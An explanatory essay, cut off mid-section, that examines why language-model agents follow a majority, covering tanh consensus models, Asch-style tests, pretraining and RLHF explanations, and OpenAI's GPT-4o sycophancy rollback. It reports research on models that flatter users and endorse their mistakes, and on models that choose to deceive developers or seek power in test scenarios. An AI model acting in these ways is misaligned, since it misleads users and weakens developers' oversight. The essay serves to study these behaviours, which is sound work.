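# Why language models follow a majority when nothing rewards it

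## What is to be explained

Majority-following, or conformity, in a language model is the tendency to choose an option because more of the other agents in its prompt have chosen it. A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The prompt is the text it has to continue, and an agent is a copy of such a model set up to act on its own, often alongside other copies. When researchers show an agent what the others have picked and then ask it to pick, most models tend to choose the more popular option. They do so even when the options are meaningless letters, neither is correct, and nobody has asked for agreement. Researchers can measure this tendency quite precisely but have not settled what causes it.

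Much of the work on conformity descends from an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s and described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). A student sat in a room with six to eight others and had to say aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. The others were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. People almost never get this task wrong when they do it alone, but Asch's 123 subjects got it wrong on 36.8% of the trials where the others did. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) compares this with its own results from Bern, which were 33%, or 25% when subjects were paid for correct answers. Psychologists explain such results by informational influence (people take the others' answers as evidence) and normative influence (people go along in order to fit in or avoid disagreement).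 Applied to a model, "normative" describes only behaviour and doesn't imply a wish to belong.

While Asch's students had a lifetime among other people to draw on, a model reading a list of opinions has its training, which comes in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, has the model predict the next token of a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to make wrong guesses less likely. The result is called a base model, and CSET's *Why do AI systems misbehave* says it can predict text but struggles to refuse harmful requests. Many developers finish pretraining with mid-training on smaller, selected data, often including instructions and answers, so a base model may already have seen a fair amount of assistant-like text.

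Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to example prompts. Preference optimisation then pushes it towards responses that people, or models used in their place, rated higher. The usual methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. Where they publish them, outsiders can look for the stage at which a behaviour appears.

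Two settings matter after training. A system prompt is a block of instructions before the conversation that sets the model's role and rules. Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives every candidate token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a low temperature, the software picks the top-scoring token nearly every time. Raising the temperature makes the other tokens more likely.

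### Two letters and a list of friends

Asch's subjects could see the right answer. *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale* (Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) examines majority following when there is no right answer.

The procedure in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) uses 50 agents, all copies of one model. Half start with one arbitrary option and half with another. At each turn, an agent picked at random sees a list of all the other agents, each under a random name such as X7v, with the option each one currently holds. The list leaves out the agent's own option. The agent is asked which option it wants to support, and its reply becomes its new opinion. The agents have no memory, so one that is picked again has no earlier position to defend and cannot notice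 that the group has been drifting. The run ends when all the agents agree or the time is up, which in the main experiment meant about ten turns per agent.

Garcia's slides on the project, *Network structures and collective behavior of AI agents*, reproduce the prompt, which is just as bare. It introduces the list as "all your friends together with the opinion they support", continues with "You must reply with the opinion you want to support" and asks for the answer in square brackets. It doesn't mention a majority, agreement or any payoff, but it does add some social framing by calling the other agents friends and the letters opinions.

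Models choose some words more often than others whatever the list contains. Given "yes" and "no", they strongly favour "yes". The researchers therefore used the letters k and z, for which any bias is slight, and swapped the two at random between turns so that the remaining bias would cancel out. Without the swap, a group could agree on k simply because every copy of the model is biased towards it.

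They tested ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic; and Llama 3 70B from Meta. All date from 2023 or 2024, so the results may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026.

Dolan reports that groups of 50 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full consensus in every trial, while groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo never did and hovered around an even split. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, which carries the University of Konstanz's announcement, all ten models tend to follow the majority. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* refers instead to "most models". Both descriptions fit the study's mathematics, because an agent can lean towards the majority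 too weakly for its group ever to agree.

### The majority force

Let the collective opinion m be the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second. It runs from −1, when everyone holds the second option, through 0 for an even split, to 1. Let P(m) be the probability that an agent looking at such a list chooses the first option. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that one formula fits the models they tested:

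P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 in the middle, so P rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals one half when the group splits evenly. The majority force β sets how steep the rise is, and only β differs between models.

Suppose an agent sees 30 others for A and 20 for B. Then m = (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. If β is 0.5, then βm is 0.1, tanh(0.1) is about 0.1, and the agent chooses A with a probability of 55%. If β is 3, then βm is 0.6, tanh(0.6) is about 0.54, and the probability is 77%. If β is 0, the probability is 50% whatever the list contains.

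Frequency matching is a useful baseline. An agent that matches frequencies chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of the list, so here it would choose A 60% of the time. Near an even split, the formula gives roughly ½(1 + βm) and frequency matching gives exactly ½(1 + m), so the two agree when β is about 1. An agent with β below 1 chooses the majority option less often than its share of the list, and an agent with β above 1 chooses it more often than its share when the majority is small.

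The behaviour of the whole group also changes at β = 1. On average, m changes at a rate of tanh(βm) − m. When β is below 1, this always pulls m back towards zero, so chance leads disappear, but when β is above 1, a small lead grows. In the example, the group with β = 0.5 drifts back from 60:40 towards an even split, and the group with β = 3 moves further towards A. This explains how GPT-3.5 Turbo could lean slightly towards the majority and still never reach consensus. Such a slight lean is weak evidence of conformity, so it seems more accurate to count the model as an exception.

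Complete agreement takes more than a β above 1. Say that everyone on the list holds A. The agent whose turn it is will still choose B with a probability of about e^(−2β), which in a group of N agents leaves about N·e^(−2β) stragglers at any moment. Bringing that number down to one requires a β of about ½ ln N, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia get the same threshold from a more careful treatment of the fluctuations.)

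Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but Dolan notes that this force, β, fell with group size in most of the models in this study. At some critical size, a model's majority force drops below the level needed for consensus. ScienceAlert gives that size as around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, roughly 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000, possibly more, for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000, the largest group in the experiment. Above the critical size, the expected time to agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents, and Garcia says consensus happens only by chance.

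Agents can follow the majority even when their group fails to reach consensus. A group of 200 agents needs a β of about 2.6 to agree completely, so with a β of 2 it will in practice never do so. Yet each of those agents, shown a unanimous list, goes along with it 98 times in 100. Because consensus is a property of the group, the individual agent's β is what needs a cause, including why it is above zero at all.

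### Telling preference from conformity

Real options are rarely as empty as k and z. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a study from May of that year, gave nine models 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political ("open borders" and "closed borders", "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels") and a few trivial, like pizza and pasta. On such pairs models have leanings of their own, and the formula needs a second number to hold them:

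P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The bias h shifts the whole curve sideways, so that it crosses 50% at m = −h. A positive h favours the first option. With h = 0.3, for instance, the agent is equally likely to choose either option when there is a 65:35 majority for the second.

If h is left out, a preference for one option is easily mistaken for conformity. Suppose one model has β = 3 and h = 0, and another has β = 0.5 and h = 1. Given the list with 30 for A and 20 for B, both choose A 77% of the time. When the counts are swapped, the first model chooses A 23% of the time, but the second still chooses it 69% of the time because its choice depends mostly on its bias toward A. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to vary the majority and measure how much the choice changes.

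The simulations by De Marzo and colleagues contain examples of both. Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, ended up at "renewable energy" from every starting point the researchers tried, so the model's bias determined the outcome for that pair. Groups running on the same model consistently settled on "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between that and "biological sex classification". When about 90% of the agents started on "biological sex classification", virtually every run stayed there, even though the model had the same leaning and only the list it was shown had changed.

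Both h and β are imperfect measures. The researchers estimate h while the model can see the list, so it does not measure how the model would answer on its own, and |h| tended to shrink as groups grew. The formula also cannot represent a model with firm preferences and no conformity, because at β = 0 it returns 50% for any h. Such a model would be fitted with a very small β and a very large h.

In the May 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues also tested groups of 20 to 500 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B (from Alibaba) and GPT-5 mini, and found that β held steady or rose slightly as the group grew. This differs from the weakening in large groups found in the Science Advances study. The models in the May 2026 study were newer, the options were meaningful, and the prompt described the others as AI agents instead of friends. Any of these might account for the difference. The weakening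 is therefore a finding about some models under one set of conditions, and an explanation of majority-following should allow for cases where it doesn't occur.

The formula itself reveals little about the cause. Physicists know it from the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the rest, and De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model obeys "the same mathematical law, with only one number changing between them". But ½[tanh(x) + 1] equals 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), the standard rule for turning the difference between two scores into a probability. Any process inside a model that widens the gap between the scores of A and B in proportion to m will produce this curve. Imitation of human writing could do that, and so could a habit of agreeing instilled by post-training, or simple counting.

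De Marzo and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 on two models and got curves that nearly overlap. If sampling supplied all the randomness, β should have fallen to a fifth of its value. Presumably most of the randomness comes from the list, which had a new order and new random names at every turn. If so, a model may almost always give the same answer to a particular list, and P(m) mostly describes how its answers vary across lists with the same majority.

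### What "no reward" means

ScienceAlert describes the agents as getting "no reward for agreeing", and De Marzo summed up the design to Dolan as "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". Both accurately describe the prompt. There was no reward in a stricter sense either, because the researchers did not train the models during the experiment, so nothing that happened in a run could strengthen or weaken any habit.

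Agreement may still have been rewarded earlier, during training. All ten models had already been through post-training. In RLHF, raters mark the responses they like better, and training makes similar responses more likely. If the raters liked being agreed with, this rewarded agreement before the models were ever tested. Pretraining makes the continuation that actually appears in a text more likely, so if popular options tend to stay popular in human writing, it also rewarded following the majority. Similarly, nobody rewarded Asch's students for agreeing during the experiment, but they had grown up among people who respond well to agreement.

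An agent with no reason to prefer k to z could answer at random, always give the first letter on the list, or go with the minority. We therefore need to explain why it follows the majority in particular, not just why it acts without a reward. The cause is something left over from training, but what that is remains an open question.

### Following, deferring and coinciding

Writers use "conformity" for at least three behaviours that can look the same from outside. One is majority-following, in which a model's choice shifts with the balance of opinion among other agents. This can happen whether or not there is a right answer. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted Asch's design to twelve models that can read images. It tested each model only on pictures the model had judged correctly every time when it saw no other answers, then added wrong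 answers from other "participants". The probability of an error rose with the number of wrong answers, and for some models it came close to certainty.

Following a majority is different from sycophancy, which usually means agreeing with or giving way to a user without new evidence. A sycophantic model defers to one person, who addresses it directly and resembles the people whose ratings shaped it. In the Science Advances study, the prompt's writer expresses no opinion about k or z, so a model that only tended to agree with its user would have nothing to agree with, unless it treated the list as a hint about what the user hoped to hear. Much of the best evidence about training concerns users. It applies to groups only to the extent that the two tendencies rise and fall together, which researchers would have to show rather than assume.

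Finally, different models may give the same answer without influencing one another. For example, several models asked separately about renewable energy may all favour it. De Marzo and colleagues compared the bias h across their nine models and found that most pairs leaned the same way on most topics, which they attributed to overlapping training text and similar alignment objectives. In the formula, h represents this kind of agreement and β represents majority-following, and either can make a group of agents unanimous.

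### Four explanations and the questions they answer

In his comments to Dolan and ScienceAlert, De Marzo described a regularity and its consequences but proposed no cause. Bellina and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers who wrote the Science Advances study, say the mechanism is an open question. They mention emergent social cognition, patterns from the training data and side effects of RLHF as possibilities. The four explanations to examine are these three, with "emergent" taken in a more modest sense, and the wording of the prompt.

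One explanation is that models learn the tendency from pretraining text, in which people often side with the majority and lists often go on as they began. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) points in this direction when it says that language-model agents have "rich priors on social behavior" before any interaction starts. Another is that post-training, especially preference optimisation, rewarded agreeable responses, and that models came to agree not only with users but with anyone whose opinion appears in the prompt. A third is that the prompt itself is mainly responsible, because a list of friends' opinions followed by a demand to choose gives the model nothing else to go on and in effect hints that the list should decide. The last is emergent computation, meaning that training built a general-purpose internal procedure, such as copying or counting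 tokens, which also happens to favour whichever option occurs more often and requires no social cognition.

These are answers to different questions. The pretraining and post-training explanations are about where a model acquired the tendency, the prompt explanation is about what triggers it on a given occasion, and emergent computation is about how the model gets from a list to a choice. All four could be true of one model. It might learn a copying procedure in pretraining, preference optimisation might then make that procedure more sensitive to opinions than to other words, and the result might show only when the model is prompted to take a side.

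These explanations still make different predictions. If a base model already has a steep β, post-training cannot be the origin of majority-following, though it may have changed its strength. If β falls to zero when the friends and the request for an opinion are removed, a procedure that only counts letters is not enough to explain the behavior. Pretraining text and emergent computation are the hardest pair to distinguish, because both could come from the same stage of training. They differ in whether it should matter that the list is about people. A model that imitates human agreement should respond less to a column of unattributed letters than to the same letters with names beside them, whereas a model that copies the most common token should respond to both alike.

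## The case for pretraining text

A language model learns most of its skill with text in pretraining, from things people wrote, so pretraining is a natural place to look for the origin of majority-following. Two quite different explanations trace the behavior to pretraining.

One explanation is that models imitate the conformity in human writing. That writing is full of people who go along with others, including committee members who side with the chair's majority, forum users who join the winning side, and teenagers in novels who pretend to like what their friends like. A model that predicts such text well will predict that a person with thirty friends who favor A and twenty who favor B picks A. When the model has to answer in that person's place, it picks A too.

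Models may also follow a majority because pretraining text teaches them to continue lists. Tables, logs, survey results and runs of similar sentences mostly go on as they began, so a model learns that the next item will probably resemble the earlier ones. If this is the cause, it doesn't matter that the opinions in the prompt come from friends, and fifty coin flips would have much the same effect as fifty opinions.

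A model could learn to follow majorities from text in which no one conformed. Suppose thirty people in a thread support A and twenty support B. The next person to post will probably support A too, but perhaps only because the thread attracts people who already like A, or because A is better. Training pushes the model towards A whether or not the earlier posts influenced that person.

### What a list predictor would do

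One advantage of list continuation is that it makes numerical predictions. Laplace's classic rule for guessing the next item in a list of two kinds is to add one imaginary item of each kind to the real ones, then use each kind's share of the total as its probability. After 30 A's and 20 B's, the rule gives A a probability of (30 + 1)/(50 + 2), or about 60%. This is the correct answer for someone who starts with no idea how common A is and assumes the items are independent draws from one source.

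With 50 items, the imaginary ones hardly matter and the rule is almost frequency matching, so it gives a β of about 1 and does not amplify the majority.

Frequency matching can't explain the consensus experiments by itself. An agent that matches frequencies is in effect copying a randomly chosen entry on the list, which physicists call the voter model. Nothing pulls the group towards agreement, so the split between options changes at random until the group happens to become unanimous. Starting from an even split, 50 agents take about 35 turns each on average (N ln 2). The groups running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus became unanimous every time within about ten turns per agent. If list continuation is behind this, something must be making the models choose the majority option more often than its share of the list.

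Sampling temperature could cause the sharpening. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, an earlier version of the *Science Advances* study, ran their main simulations at a temperature of 0.2. Dividing the scores by 0.2 multiplies the gap between them by five, which raises the odds to the fifth power. If a model gives A a 60% chance, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1, so the agent would choose A 88% of the time. Fitting the tanh curve to such agents would give a β of about 5, above the 3.5 that a thousand agents need for full consensus. A strong majority force could therefore result from frequency matching and a low temperature alone.

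A frequency matcher sampled at temperature T has a β of about 1/T near an even split. At a temperature of 0.6, our agent would choose A 66% of the time, and at 1.0 it would be back to 60%. De Marzo and colleagues tried all three temperatures and saw "no substantial difference" in the curves. The May 2026 test, at 0.1 and 0.5, also showed no substantial difference.

This rules out plain frequency matching in these models. Their answers must vary mostly between lists, not between repeated samples of the same list.

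Another form of list continuation could still account for this. A model might always repeat whichever letter is more common among the last five entries. If the entries are in random order and 60% of them are A's, most of the last five will be A's about 68% of the time. The fitted β would be about 1.9, and temperature would not affect it because the model would always give the same answer to a given list. If the model used the last nine entries, β would be about 2.5. No experiment shows that models do this, but this rule has no social content and would still produce an S-shaped curve, a β well above 1 and no dependence on temperature.

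The pretraining explanation still leaves two observations unexplained. The last five entries represent a thousand opinions as well as they represent fifty, so β should not fall as groups grow, but it did for most models in the *Science Advances* study. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the tanh curve fits badly, also went slightly against the majority when the majority was small, and merely continuing a list would not explain that.

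### Lists with nobody in them

In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary text teaches models to continue patterns in a prompt by damaging the text. They looked for pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". They identified these pairs by training a model for one step on the earlier phrase and checking whether it got better at predicting the later one. Then they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued pretraining several GPT-2 models on the altered text.

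The damage cut the models' accuracy at learning tasks from examples in the prompt by 51%, while the same amount of random damage cut it by 2%. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues excluded exact repetitions, so copying alone doesn't explain it. The models were small and old, and they had learned from intact text before the researchers made them unlearn it. Still, the result is direct evidence that pretraining text supplies the general ability needed to continue a list.

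An experiment with coin flips comes closer to the k-and-z experiment. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their instruction-tuned versions sentences like "I flipped a coin and it landed on heads, then on tails" and measured the probability each model gave to heads coming next. With no flips listed, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in words hardly changed the base models' predictions, which stayed at roughly 60–80% heads. Listing flips worked much better. Three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B noticeably closer to the right distribution, though a hundred did not make it match fully.

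So base models respond to the balance of a list even when the list contains no people, opinions or request to agree. They also give recent items more weight, as in the last-five rule. Gupta and colleagues measured this with a coin that switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. In the best fit for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a flip five places before the latest counts about half as much as the latest. In the instruction-tuned version, it counts only about 2% as much. The tuned version of Gemma 2 2B also gave older flips less weight than its base version did, but the tuned version of Mistral 7B gave them more.

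These lists do not show amplification, but *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) does. Samanta and colleagues gave seven instruction-tuned models of 3 to 70 billion parameters up to 100 coin flips and compared their predictions with Laplace's rule. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones frequently overshot, moving towards 0% or 100% when the rule was still far from either. The probabilities came directly from the models' token scores, so a low sampling temperature cannot explain the overshooting.

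This closely resembles the consensus experiments, where the more capable models had steeper curves, and it weakens the argument that a β above 1 must have a social cause. But the prompt could explain the overshoot. It was "Predict the next flip", and the best single prediction is always the more common side. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, someone who always says heads is right 75% of the time, while someone who matches the frequencies is right only 62.5% of the time. A larger model may simply be better at answering the question. These results also can't show that the overshoot comes from pretraining, since all seven models had been through post-training as well.

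### Do models conform as people do?

If models imitate people who conform, they should conform under the same conditions as people and to about the same extent. The fullest comparison is the Asch-style study by Bellina and colleagues. It tested twelve models with 3 to 34 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and Mistral families. Each model had to say which of two lines matched a reference line, which of two squares matched a reference colour, or which of two boxes held the same number of dots as a third. The prompt then included as many as ten replies from earlier participants, in neutral wording such as "I'm going with B".

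The evidence from group size is mixed. People's conformity rises quickly as the group grows and levels off after three or four others, at an error rate of about 30–40%. A few of the larger models levelled off similarly, but most showed little or no sign of it. Simple imitation also doesn't easily explain why some models err almost every time. Asch's subjects answered correctly most of the time under pressure, so a model that faithfully reproduced human behaviour would resist more often than it gave in. Imitation could still explain these errors if written accounts exaggerate conformity, or if later training turned a moderate human tendency into a near-certain one. Both are possible, but each assumption needs its own evidence.

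Conformity was strongest when the replies were unanimous, as it is in people. It fell markedly when a fifth of the replies were correct and almost vanished when half were. But an even split has no majority to follow, so list continuation predicts the second result just as well.

Changing the identity of the other participants is more informative, because it leaves the letters and their counts unchanged. When Bellina and colleagues called the participants scientists, policemen or judges, conformity rose by about 15% over the neutral wording, averaged over models. It fell when they called them kids or chatbots. Most models also conformed more when the prompt said that others would see their answer. The difference was nearly 20% for Gemma 3 27B, while Qwen2.5 32B showed no significant change. A process that only continues a list of letters would not respond to these changes, so list continuation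 cannot fully explain conformity, at least in these models.

A shared identity had the largest effect. The researchers told a model that it was, say, Italian and then labelled each reply "Italian" or with another nationality. Replies from the model's own group increased conformity by up to about 60% compared with replies from outsiders, and arbitrary groups named after letters produced the effect too. List continuation can explain this without in-group loyalty picked up from human writing, if the labels count as part of the pattern. If every entry marked "Italian" ends in B and the next answer comes from an Italian, B is the natural continuation. The same entries marked "French" would be a poorer guide to what an Italian will say.

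Difficulty also raised conformity, as it does in people. For Qwen2.5 32B on the colour task, the rank correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.97. People who are surer of themselves also tend to conform less, but a model's confidence in the right answer, measured by the score it gave that answer when alone, had no significant effect on conformity once Bellina and colleagues took difficulty into account.

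Even a closer match would be weak evidence of imitation, because other causes could produce the same match. Following others is often sensible. Mercier and Morin (2019) point out in *Majority rules* that mathematical models and simulations show how powerful it is to adopt the majority view. Scientists are more likely than children to be right, and help is worth more on a hard question. Any system that learned to use other people's answers well would therefore show several of the same effects, whether or not it had ever read about someone giving in to a group.

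Post-training is another possible cause. Bellina and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have taught models to trust humans over other AI systems, which would explain why chatbots had only a weak influence. Pretraining text also presumably includes descriptions of Asch's experiments. A prompt with three lines, one marked as the reference, is close enough to a textbook description that a model might reproduce the famous result. Pretraining text would then be the cause, but through a few accounts of experiments rather than the general record of human behaviour. Qwen2.5 32B produced nearly identical curves for lines, colours and dots, which is some evidence against this explanation, since the line task is the famous one.

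### Traces of sycophancy early in pretraining

Researchers can also examine a model's internals during pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this for four traits, including sycophancy, in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They studied agreement with a single user, not with a group.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that corresponds to a trait. To find the vector for sycophancy, the researchers had the model write about a character who agrees regardless of the facts and another who doesn't. They averaged the activations for each character and subtracted one average from the other. If adding this vector to the activations makes new text more sycophantic, the vector has captured something the model uses.

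They applied the method to 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. A usable sycophancy vector appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. It may have formed earlier, but the method only works once a model can write coherently. Vectors from early checkpoints still made the finished assistant more sycophantic, even though the direction shifted considerably during training. Results were broadly similar for a second open model, Apertus 8B, starting from its earliest published checkpoint at 1.4% of pretraining. In OLMo-3, the vector lost much of its effect at the DPO stage, which suggests that this model's post-training suppressed sycophancy.

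Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts traits that pretraining has already formed. That makes it hard to argue that preference optimisation creates sycophancy from scratch. But a model that can portray a flatterer is not necessarily sycophantic itself. The same method found a vector for "evil" just as early, and nobody takes this to mean that the model is evil by default. To predict human text, a model has to represent many kinds of characters, including stubborn dissenters. Something else must determine which of them it resembles when it answers a question about k and z. The experiment also did not test whether the direction for agreeing with a user influences how a model responds to a list of strangers.

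### Changing the text

The most convincing test would be to change the pretraining text and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this for another kind of behaviour. They pretrained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their pretraining text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and one on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two others were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions, behaving well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

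The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or seeking power. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the one trained on filtered text 31%, the one with extra bad examples 51% and the one with extra good examples 9%. The good examples also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on scenarios that none of the synthetic documents covered, while the bad examples made no difference there. After identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with extra good examples.

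A fairly small amount of text can change how a model chooses, and the change can outlast post-training. Tice and colleagues included sycophancy among their topics, but their scenarios do not vary how many others favour each action, so the result bears on majority-following only by analogy. Their synthetic documents were about AI systems rather than people, which points to a source of majority-following that the imitation account tends to overlook. Models may follow majorities partly because they have read about AI systems that cooperate and agree. If so, a model might follow the majority more when the prompt describes the others as AI agents than when it calls them friends.

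The form of the text may matter as well as its content. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) sets up a comparison between synthetic documents that favour compassion towards animals and question-and-answer pairs with similar content, to test the hypothesis that documents generalise better. A similar comparison for conformity could use stories in which people go along with a group, stories in which they hold out, and plain lists with lopsided counts. If the stories changed β and the lists did not, that would favour imitation as the explanation, and the reverse result would favour list continuation.

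There would be strong evidence against imitation if models pretrained on much more and much less text about people giving in to groups ended up with the same β. List continuation could not explain any model that had a steep curve for friends' opinions and a flat one for the same letters in a bare column. Both explanations would be weaker if base models ignored majorities that their post-trained versions follow. Testing this requires checkpoints from different stages of training. A defender could still say that pretraining had left a hidden tendency that post-training brought out, but would then have to explain why post-training did not bring out the equally well-documented human habit of disagreeing instead.

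## The case for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training is when developers start to reward a model for how it answers, which makes it an obvious suspect when a model agrees too readily. The usual argument has four steps:

1. People who compare two responses tend to prefer the one that agrees with the user.
2. A preference model, which learns to predict these ratings and then stands in for the raters, picks up the same taste.
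3. Reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards responses that the preference model scores highly, so it agrees more often.
4. The habit spreads from the user to anyone whose opinion appears in the prompt, including fifty friends with a view on k and z.

Researchers have tested the first three steps directly, but only for agreement with a single user. Majority-following depends on the fourth step, and the evidence for that step is indirect.

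### What raters reward

In an early test, described in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues wrote prompts in which users described their views, for instance on politics or philosophy, before asking a multiple-choice question about them. Models tended to pick the user's view. Perez and colleagues suspected that flaws in human ratings were the cause, but their own results gave this little support. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the 2022 study found large pretrained models already agreed with users, and that RLHF neither added to this agreement nor removed it.

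*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 labelled the pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these labels. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the raters also favoured truthful responses.

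Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, rechecked this step with a grader that distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement. In the Anthropic data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

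Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. Where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. The evidence therefore supports the first step only weakly, and the result depends on who does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when the data contain many valid claims, raters could reward agreement for good reasons and a model could still learn that agreement is rewarded.

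### From a small tilt to a habit

Sharma and colleagues tested the second step on the preference model used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 misconceptions, each with a persuasive response that endorsed the mistake and others that corrected it. The model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because it favored fuller answers and the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

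Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found a similar bias toward agreement in public preference models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

They also worked out how such a tilt affects training. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(s·r), where r is the response's reward and s is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If every agreeing response earns g more than every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(s·g). With s·g = 1, a model that agreed 25% of the time would agree 48% of the time after training, while one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%.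 A small tilt therefore matters most where the model was undecided, as it is between k and z, because it has no reason of its own to prefer either.

By the same mathematics, agreement becomes rarer wherever corrections receive more reward. Shapira and colleagues confirmed both effects by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they drew more samples, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement received more reward and fell on the others.

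This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results for the third step. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same preference model to select the best of several responses reduced other forms. The model was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

AI judges can also bias models towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on rubrics that emphasised one of 20 values or its opposite. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% when the rubric emphasised the value and 36.9% when it emphasised the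 opposite. They had picked these values because they were likely to favour sycophancy, and 20 random values produced effects in both directions. The experiment shows that rubrics can increase sycophancy without mentioning it, but doesn't measure how often they do.

### The GPT-4o update

A case from deployment fits the first three steps. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

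OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company had no deployment test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off.

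The case suggests that a change in rewards can quickly make a widely used model more agreeable, and that other rewards can limit that agreeableness. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's account also covers only how the model treated its users, not how it responded to other agents' opinions.

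### Agreement from neutral data

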